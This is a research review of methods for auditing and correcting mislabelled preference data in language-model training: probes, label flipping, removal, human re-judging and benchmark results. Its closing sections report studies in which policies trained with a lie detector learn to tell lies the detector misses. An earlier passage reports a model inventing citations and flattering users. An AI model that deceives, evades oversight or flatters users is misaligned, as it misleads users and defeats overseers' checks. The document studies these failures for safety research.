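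Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that the data contain systematically mislabelled comparisons. The evidence is weaker than that, because reversing any large set of labels that reward compliance should make a model refuse more, whether or not the original labels were mistakes. The ranking measures how much a label promotes the behaviour, not whether the label is wrong. For example, one label at the bottom of the list marks a refusal as better than a sarcastic critique of a children's TV programme. Many people would call that an error, but this probe would never flag it.

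The experiment also provides limited evidence about human raters, because GPT-4o labelled the responses using a rubric, so any errors were an AI's. The researchers had to know about the behaviour before they could build the vector. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but others can check it because the data and models are public.

With a follow-up method, researchers don't need to know the behaviour in advance. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes how Bhalla and colleagues run a model over a preference dataset to predict which concepts DPO will strengthen. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model then learned. In a dataset of 260,000 comparisons used for later OLMo models, the method found a cluster that rewarded stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Ai2, the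 institute that develops OLMo, says few researchers would think to test for this.

Another cluster is closer to a rater error. After DPO, the model gave many more links in answers on sensitive topics, and the researchers found that nearly all were made up. The labels had apparently rewarded answers that looked well sourced. Changing the data or the training only partly reduced the invented links and didn't fully remove the model's tendency to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics.

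Other attempts to change behaviour by removing training examples have had mixed results. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that a model trained on only 5% of a dataset, selected by a simple filter based on an activation vector, followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset and showed less harmful behaviour. But in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the SFT examples that seemed most responsible for various habits of an OLMo model, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, and most of the habits barely changed. Refusal, the behaviour Xiao and Aranguri studied, was an exception. Both results concern example responses rather than comparisons, but they are a reason not to assume that a 63% reduction is typical.

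### Finding patterns of preference

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for patterns across a whole dataset. They convert each response into a text embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and subtract one response's vector from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then represents each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning, controlling for length. The embeddings come from a separate commercial model, so this is not strictly a probe on the activations of the model in training, but the arithmetic is much the same.

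Using this method, Movva and colleagues found that raters in different datasets have opposite preferences. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and the winning response was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. They flipped the 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels on which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores did not change significantly.

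Such a feature identifies a pattern, but a developer still has to decide whether the pattern is a mistake. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. The researchers read the comparisons and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so the drop wasn't necessarily a sign that raters were indifferent to the environment. Flipping those labels would have taught a model to mention sustainability even when it was irrelevant.

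In HH-RLHF, raters also marked down responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, by 14 points. This preference could favour confident falsehoods, but the method cannot show whether the confident answers were false. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness.

### Length, style and popular falsehoods

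The main objection to all these methods is that a probe may track something that only correlates with the property it is meant to detect. For example, correct answers in its training data may be shorter, more formal or more hedged than incorrect ones. The probe can then score well on similar data without detecting truth, and an audit based on it would flag labels because the rater preferred a different style.

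Purely procedural errors can inflate a probe's accuracy. Kirin had earlier reported that a small network could pick the preferred response in HH-RLHF 95.2% of the time. In that test the preferred response always came first, and the network had learned to favour the first position. Swapping the order cut its accuracy to 19%, and averaging over both orders gave 64.7%. An auditor who forgot to shuffle the order could repeat this mistake, flag only 5% of the labels and conclude that the data were clean. Kirin also withdrew a figure of 84.5% for a linear probe, because its test examples were derived from comparisons it had trained on.

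An auditor can next check whether the probe is only detecting length by training a classifier on length alone and seeing how much the probe adds. On HH-RLHF, Kirin found that length and the overall size of the activations predicted the label 52.9% of the time, against 61.5% for the probe, so the probe had learned something beyond those two features. On LLMBar, the probe compares much less favourably because length alone predicts the label so well.

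Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore applied stricter controls. They measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and removed from the activations whatever these features could predict. Accuracy on LLMBar fell from 84.6% to 68.6%. Accuracy was 50.7% when they also shuffled the labels before training. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4%, while the models' verdicts scored 48.2%. A substantial part, but not all, of the original advantage thus came from surface features.

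The controls test for different problems. Training a probe on shuffled labels shows whether it is flexible enough to fit noise, but a probe that relies only on length would easily pass that test. Removing surface features works only for features that someone thought to measure, and it may also remove real information, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. For the behaviour vector from OLMo 2, the check was retraining on the changed data, which showed that the flagged labels affected the behaviour, whatever else they had in common.

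None of this tests whether probes can detect popular falsehoods. A model learns from text in which some misconceptions appear more often than their corrections. A contrast-pair probe is meant to pick out the ending that fits what the model has learned, so if the model has absorbed a misconception, the probe may score it as true. A probe trained on checked statements has the same weakness if they are all easy ones, such as the capitals of countries, because most people already believe the right answer and the probe could learn to track common belief instead of truth.

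To tell whether a probe tracks truth or common belief, an auditor needs fact-checked statements that most people get wrong, on topics outside the probe's training data. Accuracy on these statements matters more than average accuracy over all statements. A probe that tracks common belief will usually match the raters' labels, so it will miss the mistakes they share and may flag the few correct labels on those items.

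## Removing, flipping or re-judging a flagged comparison

The third premise of the case for auditing is that people can correct flagged labels without handing the whole judgement to the model. Whether this holds depends on what the auditor does with those labels. Flipping every flagged label, or penalising flagged responses without an adjudicator, leaves the judgement entirely to the model. Only an adjudicator can overrule the detector and still keep the comparison in the dataset.

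### The same flags under each treatment

Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons have wrong labels, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the 90,000 correct labels. It then flags 8,000 wrong labels and 9,000 correct ones, so its precision is 47%. The 2,000 wrong labels it misses stay in the data whatever the auditor does with the flags.

Flipping all 17,000 flagged labels corrects 8,000 and makes 9,000 wrong. With the 2,000 errors that weren't flagged, that leaves 11,000 errors, up from 10,000. Removing the flagged comparisons leaves 2,000 errors among the remaining 83,000. If an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time re-judges the flagged comparisons, 850 of them will be wrong, for a total of 2,850 errors. If the same adjudicator re-judged 17,000 comparisons chosen at random, 850 of them would be wrong and 8,300 errors would remain in the rest, for a total of 9,150.

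Removing comparisons leaves less data, and error counts don't account for that loss. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that random flips at an error rate ε multiply the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². For a rough comparison, the last column of the table divides each dataset's size by this factor.

| Treatment | Comparisons left | Wrong labels | Error rate | Worth in error-free comparisons |
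|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 64,000 |
| Flip all flagged | 100,000 | 11,000 | 11% | 60,800 |
| Remove all flagged | 83,000 | 2,000 | 2.4% | 75,200 |
| Re-judge the 17,000 flagged | 100,000 | 2,850 | 2.85% | 88,900 |
| Re-judge 17,000 at random | 100,000 | 9,150 | 9.15% | 66,700 |

Removing the flagged comparisons is better than doing nothing, even though it discards 9,000 correct labels. Re-judging them is better still, but it costs more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that a carefully checked comparison costs $0.10 to $0.70, so 17,000 would cost $1,700 to $11,900. Its team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week, so the work would take them six to nine weeks.

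### How precise the flags have to be

Let F be the number of flagged labels and q the precision. Flipping removes qF errors and creates (1 − q)F new ones, so the number of errors changes by

(1 − q)F − qF = (1 − 2q)F

This is negative only if q is greater than one half. In terms of the true positive rate t, the false positive rate f and the share b of labels that are wrong, flipping helps only if

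t / f > (1 − b) / b

With 10% of labels wrong, flipping every flagged label corrects more labels than it corrupts only if the detector flags wrong labels at more than nine times the rate at which it flags right ones. The detector in the example flags them at eight times the rate.

Removing flagged comparisons requires less precision than flipping them. It lowers the error rate whenever the detector's precision q is greater than b, meaning the detector does better than flagging at random. Re-judging by an adjudicator with accuracy a leaves a share 1 − a of the flagged labels wrong, while flipping leaves 1 − q. Re-judging therefore beats flipping whenever a is greater than q, and it improves on the original labels whenever a is greater than 1 − q, which is only 53% here. On randomly chosen comparisons, an adjudicator would have to be right more than 90% of the time to improve the labels.

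Precision can also vary widely within a dataset. In the earlier case of 1,000 comparisons between a confident false answer and a hesitant correct one, raters got 730 wrong. A detector with the same 80% and 10% rates would flag 584 of the wrong labels and 27 of the right ones, a precision of 96%. Flipping the flagged labels would cut the errors in this group from 730 to 173, even though flipping every flagged label in the whole dataset adds errors. An auditor should therefore estimate precision separately for each kind of comparison by having people re-judge a random sample of the flags. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a precision of 47% from one above one half.

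### Removal against flipping in PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Ten of the methods are five detectors, each combined with removal and with flipping:

- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method flags the label if the rejected one scores higher.
- Eight models trained on the dataset itself supply an average reward gap, and the method flags the labels with the lowest gaps.
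- Six public reward models vote, and the method flags labels that all six oppose.
- The same six models vote, and the method flags labels that a majority opposes.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it to predict each response, and the method flags labels according to the difference.

The other three methods only remove data. One filters by the predictability score of the chosen response, and two select prompts for complexity or diversity.

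For each version of the data, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then applied DPO. A reward model that had not taken part in the cleaning scored the trained model's responses. Each cell of the table gives the average score with removal, then with flipping:

| Detector | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
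| GPT-4o | 6.113 / 5.766 | 4.189 / 3.991 | 6.928 / 5.745 | 5.657 / 5.300 |
| Average reward gap | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
| Majority vote | 7.287 / 7.010 | 4.253 / 4.028 | 8.478 / 3.179 | 6.834 / 5.458 |
| Predictability gap | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |

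Removing flagged comparisons scored higher than flipping them in 16 of the 20 pairs. Removal also scored higher than no cleaning in 13 of 20 cases, while flipping did so in only three. Removal by majority vote had the highest score of all 13 methods on every dataset.

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept prompts tended to contain a clear instruction or a specific question. Many of the flagged ones were greetings, vague questions or requests for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Flipping the label cannot fix such a comparison, and some of the flagged labels were already correct. The source-aware rule of Yeh and colleagues mixes flipping and removal for a similar reason. The training procedure probably also makes flipping look worse, because a wrongly flipped label makes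 the model imitate the worse response even before DPO starts.

The most dramatic and strangest result came from PKU-SafeRLHF. Removing the labels that all six models oppose roughly halved the score, but removing the larger set that a majority opposes, which includes all of those labels, raised it by a third. Removing the smaller set, flipping it, and flipping the larger set all gave scores of about 3.2. The model may have switched to another style of answer in all three cases, so these low scores are weak evidence about the quality of the labels. Two other reward models also scored these three treatments well below no cleaning, and majority-vote removal well above it, so the difference is not specific to one scorer.

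Swapping labels worked better than removing comparisons on OLMo 2, but the aim was to reverse a behaviour, which doesn't require the original labels to be wrong.

### Whether the gains come from fixing errors

Yeh and Li had no ground-truth labels, so they could not measure how many wrong labels each method caught or how many right ones it flagged. The benchmark therefore shows only which cleaned datasets produce models that score well, and does not directly test the precision rule.

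Reward models did both the best cleaning and much of the scoring. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the main scoring model as a derivative of the earlier Skywork reward models, one of which was on the voting committee. The scorer and that committee member may therefore judge responses similarly. However, majority-vote removal also ranked first on all four datasets under another scorer, OffsetBias, so this similarity probably doesn't explain its whole advantage.

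The benchmark's other measure is the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o rated the new model's response at least as high as the response from the model trained on uncleaned data. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models that tied on a third of the prompts would each score 67%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58%, although ten of them lowered the average reward.

Selecting complex prompts produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that cleaning fixes rater errors. This method assigns topic tags to each prompt, keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags and ignores the labels. It had the benchmark's highest win-or-tie rates on Anthropic-HH (76%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (78%), slightly ahead of majority-vote removal, and it also raised the average reward on both. Complex prompts may lead to better responses and clearer choices, but the smaller amount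 of training could also help. On Anthropic-HH, 6,000 comparisons are less than 4% of the data. In batches of 64, they produce about 94 DPO updates instead of about 2,500, so the policy has less opportunity to move away from its starting point. Removing the same number of comparisons at random would have tested whether less training helps, but none of the 13 methods does this.

Checking the labels seems to help more than selecting complex prompts alone. Yeh and Li repeated their test of the two methods with five base models on the four datasets. Majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 15 of the 20 cases, and selecting complex prompts did so in 10. With eight training algorithms, removal raised it in 30 of 32 cases and prompt selection in 25. Removal helped on all four datasets even with robust DPO, which is designed to cope with wrong labels.

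### Flipping as part of training

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, object that removal wastes information, because a method can still learn from a reversed label if it detects the reversal. Their method gives every label three weights, for keeping it, flipping it and treating the comparison as a tie. The weights depend on how far the policy's reward gap for the label is above or below the recent average. Training starts with ordinary DPO and returns to it wherever no weight clearly dominates.

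In a test with a small Qwen model, the full method beat ordinary DPO 59.0% of the time, averaged over four sets of prompts. The win rate was 51.6% without flipping, and 53.4% for a version that only gave doubtful labels less weight. This is evidence against a general rule that removal is better. But the researchers chose the four sets because the effect was clearest there, and the full method lost to DPO on two others.

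The gain also doesn't show that the flipped labels were wrong. When Cho and colleagues deliberately reversed 5% of the labels, the method put 26.5% of its total weight on flipping. The method compares each gap with the average, so it can favour flipping a label that the policy agrees with if the policy agrees more strongly with most other labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from preventing overconfidence in the policy. Cho and colleagues say that the weights are not an audit of the dataset, and that the signal may fail when the policy and its frozen starting copy share systematic errors. RW-DPO, by contrast, adjusts only labels that the policy contradicts, and in simulations by Luo and colleagues its flags were substantially more precise than those of other recent correction methods.

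### What removal costs

In the example, the 9,000 correct labels that removal discards are unlikely to be a random sample. Detectors raise more false alarms on close, unusual or subjective comparisons, so the remaining data become easier and more uniform. When Yeh and Li removed 10% to 40% of UltraFeedback by average reward gap, the score fell steadily from 3.992 to 3.731 as they removed more. It was 4.109 with no cleaning.

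Flipping or removing flagged labels can also suppress minority preferences. In the earlier example of raters split 60 to 40 between a short and a long answer, flipping half of the minority's labels raised the policy's preference for the short answer from 58 to 1 to about a million to one. Removing those labels instead makes the split 75 to 25 and the ratio about 59,000 to 1, a smaller increase that still leaves the policy almost never choosing the long answer.

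*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps the comparisons that an audit by reward gap would remove. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps those where a general reward model disagrees with the group's label, because they may show a distinct cultural preference, and discards those where the two agree. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether to keep or remove a comparison, so an auditor has to know who gave the label and what the question was about.

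Some removed comparisons never reflected a clear preference for one response. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), people could select more than one response, and doing so was the most common choice across 321 judgements. Forcing a single choice turns two acceptable answers into a winner and a loser. An adjudicator who can mark a comparison as a tie can preserve the information that both were acceptable, which removal would delete.

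### Adjudicators who repeat the error or follow the flag

The example's 95% accuracy is optimistic for people working unaided. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people without language-model tools matched carefully verified labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. With an 81% accurate adjudicator, the example ends with 5,230 errors instead of 2,850, which is still about half the original number. Re-judging the same number of comparisons chosen at random would leave 11,530 errors, more than there were originally.

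An average accuracy also doesn't show where the mistakes fall. If the adjudicator shares the original raters' misconception on half of the 8,000 flagged errors and is 95% accurate on everything else, 6,650 errors remain. Having more people of the same kind re-judge the comparisons is therefore a poor way to fix systematic error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways of having people check comparisons and trained a reward model on each result. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the samples they were given. The score rose by 1.1 points when annotators also had guidelines written for each comparison, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. Much of an adjudicator's advantage thus seems to come from having guidelines and tools for checking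 the responses.

The opposite danger is that the adjudicator defers to the detector. If the adjudicator accepts the flag without re-judging the comparison in half of the 17,000 cases, 6,925 errors remain. If the adjudicator does this in every case, 11,000 remain, the same as flipping every flagged comparison.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied such deference at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, some of them with help from an AI fact-checker. The main test used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and was right only 60.5% of the time. Raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did better than unaided raters when it was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so they gained no significant benefit overall. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the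 time when the fact-checker was right, against 71.3% for unaided raters, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

Jain and colleagues then accepted the fact-checker's confident verdicts and gave the uncertain sentences to raters who had the evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But in a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

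More recent results are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, reasoning, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of human raters 49.9%. Sending questions to people according to confidence raised overall accuracy to only 69.3%, partly because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. On questions where the model was unsure, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People mostly adopted good suggestions and seldom caught bad ones, so their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

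In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who checked labels that an AI had already filled in had a weak tendency to report too few errors. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference, so motivation does not seem to solve the problem.

These studies concern single answers and labels, but they suggest how to set up an audit. The auditor should hide both the original label and the detector's verdict from the adjudicator, but show the evidence. Since adjudicators may guess that everything they receive is suspect, the auditor should also mix in some unflagged comparisons. The new judgements on these should not replace the old labels, because that could add errors. Among 3,000 unflagged comparisons in the example, about 72 labels are wrong, and replacing them all with the judgements of an adjudicator who is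 right 95% of the time would leave about 150 wrong.

The adjudicator can sometimes be a language model instead of a person. The Skywork team found that language models with tools were more reliable than its annotators on mathematics and code. Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the model on only one set of questions, which tested the ability to detect deception. A model can adjudicate well where it can run code or look up a source, but using one is risky where it may share the detector's mistakes.

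### Curation by people and models together

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses a small share of human-verified labels to filter 40 million comparisons from public datasets. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the comparisons. After the rounds of retrieval and relabelling described earlier, the team trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified labels alone. For most of the remaining data, the pipeline kept a label if it agreed with this model and with either a second reward model or a group of language models. This left 26 million comparisons.

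The team then had people judge samples of the labels that different filters would keep or flip:

| Filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier public reward models, combined | 71% | 60% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and second reward model | 86% | 92% |

The last column is the precision of the flags. For every 100 flips, the public models' filter would correct 60 labels and spoil 40, a net gain of 20, while the final filter would have a net gain of 84. People still disagreed with 14% of the labels that the final filter kept, so agreement between the models doesn't guarantee that a label is right.

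The precision rule implies that flipping should help only when the flags are accurate enough, and another Skywork experiment fits that prediction. At each of nine stages, the team trained one reward model on the filtered data and another on the same data plus the rejected comparisons with their labels flipped. When human labels guided the filter, adding the flipped comparisons helped at every stage, and at the last stage it raised the average benchmark score from 79.0 to 83.0. Without human guidance, adding them lowered the score at seven of the nine stages. The team did not verify the flipped comparisons in detail, and it warns that some of the discarded ones were neither wrong nor useless. Its annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the method has been tested less on minority tastes.

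*RLTHF* directly compares targeted and random re-judging. Per human judgement, targeting improved the reward model's accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection on Anthropic-HH and 5.3 times as much on summaries. In the 100,000-comparison example, targeting removes 7,150 errors and random selection removes 850, a ratio of 8.4. But *RLTHF*'s experiment treated the existing human labels as correct, so its adjudicator could neither defer nor repeat a mistake.

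Correcting labels was not enough on its own, however. Over five rounds on Anthropic-HH, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers added the human corrections without repeating them in the training data or leaving out the doubtful labels nearby, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human judgements. A few thousand corrected labels can easily be outweighed by many more uncorrected ones of the same kind. An auditor who can re-judge only some of the flagged comparisons may therefore do best to give the corrected ones extra weight and remove the most doubtful of the rest.

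## Whether models trained on audited labels become honest

The fourth premise of the case for auditing is that a detector used only on labels is under less optimization pressure than one that supplies the reward. Two papers from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, come closest to testing it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models on preference labels that a lie detector had helped produce. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. In both papers, some policies learned to exploit the detector's mistakes even though the detector took no part in training them. Whether this happened depended mainly on how many lies the detector caught, the training algorithm and the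 strength of the KL penalty.

### How SOLiD produces its labels

Cundy and Gleave tested the method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), on DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples that they had language models write. In each example, an AI assistant has several pieces of information, at least one of them sensitive, and a user asks a question that touches on the sensitive information. Each example includes a truthful response and a deceptive one that contradicts the information. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

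The labels come about in three steps:

1. Experts mark the deceptive response in 5% of the examples, and the researchers train a linear probe on these. The probe reads the original model's activations in a middle layer, at the end of the response.
2. The probe scores every response in the remaining examples and flags those above a threshold.
3. Experts judge the flagged responses, and cheaper raters, who tend to believe lies, judge the rest.

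The experts and raters are simulated. An unflagged lie scores 2, a truthful response 1 and a flagged lie −1, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into labels. An unflagged lie beats the truth with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%, the same rate as in the earlier example of confident false answers. A flagged lie beats the truth with probability σ(−1 − 1), or 12%. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the flagged lie, which would fit a gap of three points instead of two. Hollinsworth and colleagues use the same scores and give 12%.

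The experts are the adjudicators in this scheme. In an ordinary audit, someone labels the data before the detector runs, but this scheme would produce the same dataset if the cheap raters labelled everything first and the experts then re-judged whatever the probe flagged.

### How a blind spot reaches the policy

Let t be the detector's true positive rate. Every comparison sets a truth against a lie, so the share of wrong labels is

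0.12 · t + 0.73 · (1 − t)

Cundy and Gleave used 58,500 comparisons for preference training. The formula implies these figures:

| Lies flagged | Unflagged lies in the data | Wrong labels | Share of wrong labels that favour unflagged lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17,550 | 30% | 72% |
| 90% | 5,850 | 18% | 41% |
| 99% | 585 | 13% | 6% |

Raising the detection rate from 70% to 99% removes only slightly more than half of the wrong labels, but it cuts the number of unflagged lies by a factor of 30. This matters because errors on flagged and unflagged lies affect a reward model differently. Experts choose the truth over a flagged lie 88% of the time, so their mistakes behave like random flips and the reward model still learns that such lies are worse. When a lie is unflagged, most labels favour it, so the errors are systematic.

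A reward model can predict the labels better if it learns which lies the probe tends to miss. It is well placed to learn this because it starts as a copy of the model whose activations the probe reads. It therefore becomes a rough imitation of the detector and gives its highest scores to lies that resemble the unflagged ones. If it could not distinguish flagged from unflagged lies, it would score the truth higher than lies whenever lies won fewer than half of all comparisons. By the formula, that happens at any detection rate above about 38%, so 70% would be more than enough in that case.

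On-policy training then makes the kinds of lies that the detector misses more common. Cundy and Gleave used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt from the policy and favours those that score above the group's average. Their policy generated eight responses per prompt and 150,000 in all. If one of the eight is such a lie, it gets the highest score and similar responses become more likely. The detector ran only once, on fixed text, before this training began.

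DPO uses the same labels, but the policy sees only one pair of responses per prompt, both written by other models, and never gets a score for a new attempt. It can learn that lies win a certain share of comparisons, but it has much less evidence about which features made a particular lie win.

### What happened at different detection rates

With GRPO and a detection rate below about 70%, the policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, lied in more than 85% of its responses, and the detector used for labelling missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, the share of lies stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as detection got worse. Cundy and Gleave examined three of the trained policies more closely, on 100 prompts each:

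| Training algorithm | Lies flagged during labelling | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in 22% of its responses. SOLiD made it more honest with a strong detector and far less honest with a weak one. DPO lowered the rate modestly, to 15%, so part of its advantage may be that it changes a fairly honest model less.

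Under GRPO, policies switch abruptly from deceptive to honest as the detection rate rises, but the exact threshold is uncertain. It is 70% or 75% in the paper's main text and about 60% in an appendix. The threshold also depends on the reward model. When the researchers trained a reward model on the underlying scores of 2, 1 and −1 instead of the noisy labels, policies became honest only at detection rates above about 75%. They treat this reward model as a stand-in for a more capable one, which would need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses. A detection rate that is high enough for today's reward models may be too low for better ones.

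The researchers also measured how well this second reward model had learned the blind spot. It recognised about 55% of unflagged lies when the detection rate was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. Over the same range, the policy's rate of lying fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the moderate change in recognition fully explains the large change in behaviour. The change in behaviour may be larger because the policy's preferences depend exponentially on the reward gap. With the KL coefficient β at the researchers' default of 0.1, the formula for the best policy implies that a shift of 0.6 in the reward gap between a lie and the truth multiplies the odds of the lie by about 400.

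Under the same formula, a stronger KL penalty (a higher β) makes unflagged lies less likely. An unflagged lie scores one point more than the truth. If the reward model learns this difference exactly, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of telling such a lie by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but by only about 7 at β = 0.5. At a detection rate of about 68%, the researchers found that the share of lies fell towards zero as they raised β. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and the text also became less varied and fluent. At a detection rate of about 91%, β made much less difference.

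A strong penalty only helps if the starting model is honest. The starting model here was honest because Llama-3.1-8B had already been trained for honesty, and fine-tuning it on the chosen responses, many of which were lies, did not teach it to lie at a substantial rate. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models are using increasingly weak penalties (lower values of β), so a penalty strong enough to preserve honesty may be impractical for them.

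### Whether the detector still works afterwards

An auditor might accept some risk in training if the same probe could still monitor the finished model. Cundy and Gleave found that the probe could still partly detect lies. Nearly all responses from the policy that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many scored much higher than truthful responses. A lower threshold would catch more lies but raise more false alarms. The trade-off is worse for the DPO policy, because 85% of its responses were truthful and many of those would be flagged.

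These scores come from the original model reading the policy's text, so changes in the policy's own activations did not affect them, and the policy could escape detection only by writing different text. To check whether this had made their results look better than they were, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new probe on the policy's own activations. The share of undetected lies changed by no more than the variation between runs. So the policies had not also learned to hide lies from a probe on their own activations, but the new probe, trained on the same kind of examples as the first, did not catch the lies the first had missed. The researchers didn't try a probe trained on the policy's own lies, which might do better.

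### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied SOLiD to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its starting point. With 99% of lies flagged during labelling, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and 14% of responses from the 405-billion-parameter one. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

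A rate of 14% is still high for a detector that catches 99% of the lies in the dataset. It is high partly because the measure counts a lie as undetected unless the probe scores it above 0.999. The threshold used in labelling was lower and would probably have caught some of these lies. Another source of error is GPT-4o, which judged which responses were lies and agreed with a human annotator on 86% of a sample of 50.

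It is also unclear how much of the improvement with size is due to SOLiD. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, partly because small models make up facts. In a statistical analysis, the researchers found that a policy's rate of undetected lies depended about equally on how strongly its reward model preferred unflagged lies and how often the policy told undetected lies before reinforcement learning. At detection rates of up to 80%, larger reward models preferred unflagged lies more strongly, which should make policies less honest, but larger models still ended up more honest because they had started out more honest. When at least 90% of lies were flagged, reinforcement learning reduced the larger models' undetected lies below their starting level, which is better evidence that the method works.

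The collapse at lower detection rates was less steep than in 2025. At a 70% detection rate, a judge using the 2025 instructions found that the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B lied in 57.5% of its responses. The figure was 74% under the 2026 instructions, which also count answers that mislead without contradicting the facts outright. When people reviewed this policy's responses on which the two judges disagreed, they sided with the stricter judge 85% of the time. The earlier paper may therefore have underestimated how deceptive its policies were, including the ones it classed as mostly honest. The researchers think the slope was gentler mainly because they controlled the KL divergence differently and trained the reward model for less time.

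### Leaving out the experts

SOLiD saves expert labour only if lies are fairly rare. In DolusChat half of all responses are lies, so with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, experts have to judge 54,600 of 120,000 responses. Cundy and Gleave compare this with having experts check the same number of randomly chosen responses. Random checks would catch about 45% of lies and give the average lie a score of 0.64, below the score of 1 for a truthful response. Neither approach would favour a policy that lies indiscriminately.

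If only 10% of responses are lies, the detector has a clear advantage over random checks. A cheaper probe that flags 80% of lies and 5% of truthful responses would require 18,000 expert judgements, including those needed to train it, and give the average lie a score of −0.4. The same number of random checks would leave the average lie at about 1.5, so lying would still be rewarded. However, this comparison leaves out one advantage of random checks, which is that a reward model can't learn which kinds of lies they miss. An auditor who worries about evasion could therefore have experts judge some randomly chosen comparisons as well as the flagged ones.

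A variant called SOLiD-Defer uses no experts after the probe is trained. Any flagged response automatically gets a score of −1, even if it is truthful. In the example above, this saves 48,600 expert judgements. In the first experiments, SOLiD-Defer worked about as well as the standard method at detection rates between 50% and 90%, but deception rose again above 90%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that truthful responses flagged by mistake give the reward model extra information about the detector.

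Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this rise. At detection rates of 90% or more, both versions led to undetected lies in roughly 10% to 20% of responses. The two versions differ only in how they treat false positives, and there were few of those on DolusChat. Even a threshold that caught every lie flagged only 10.3% of truthful responses.

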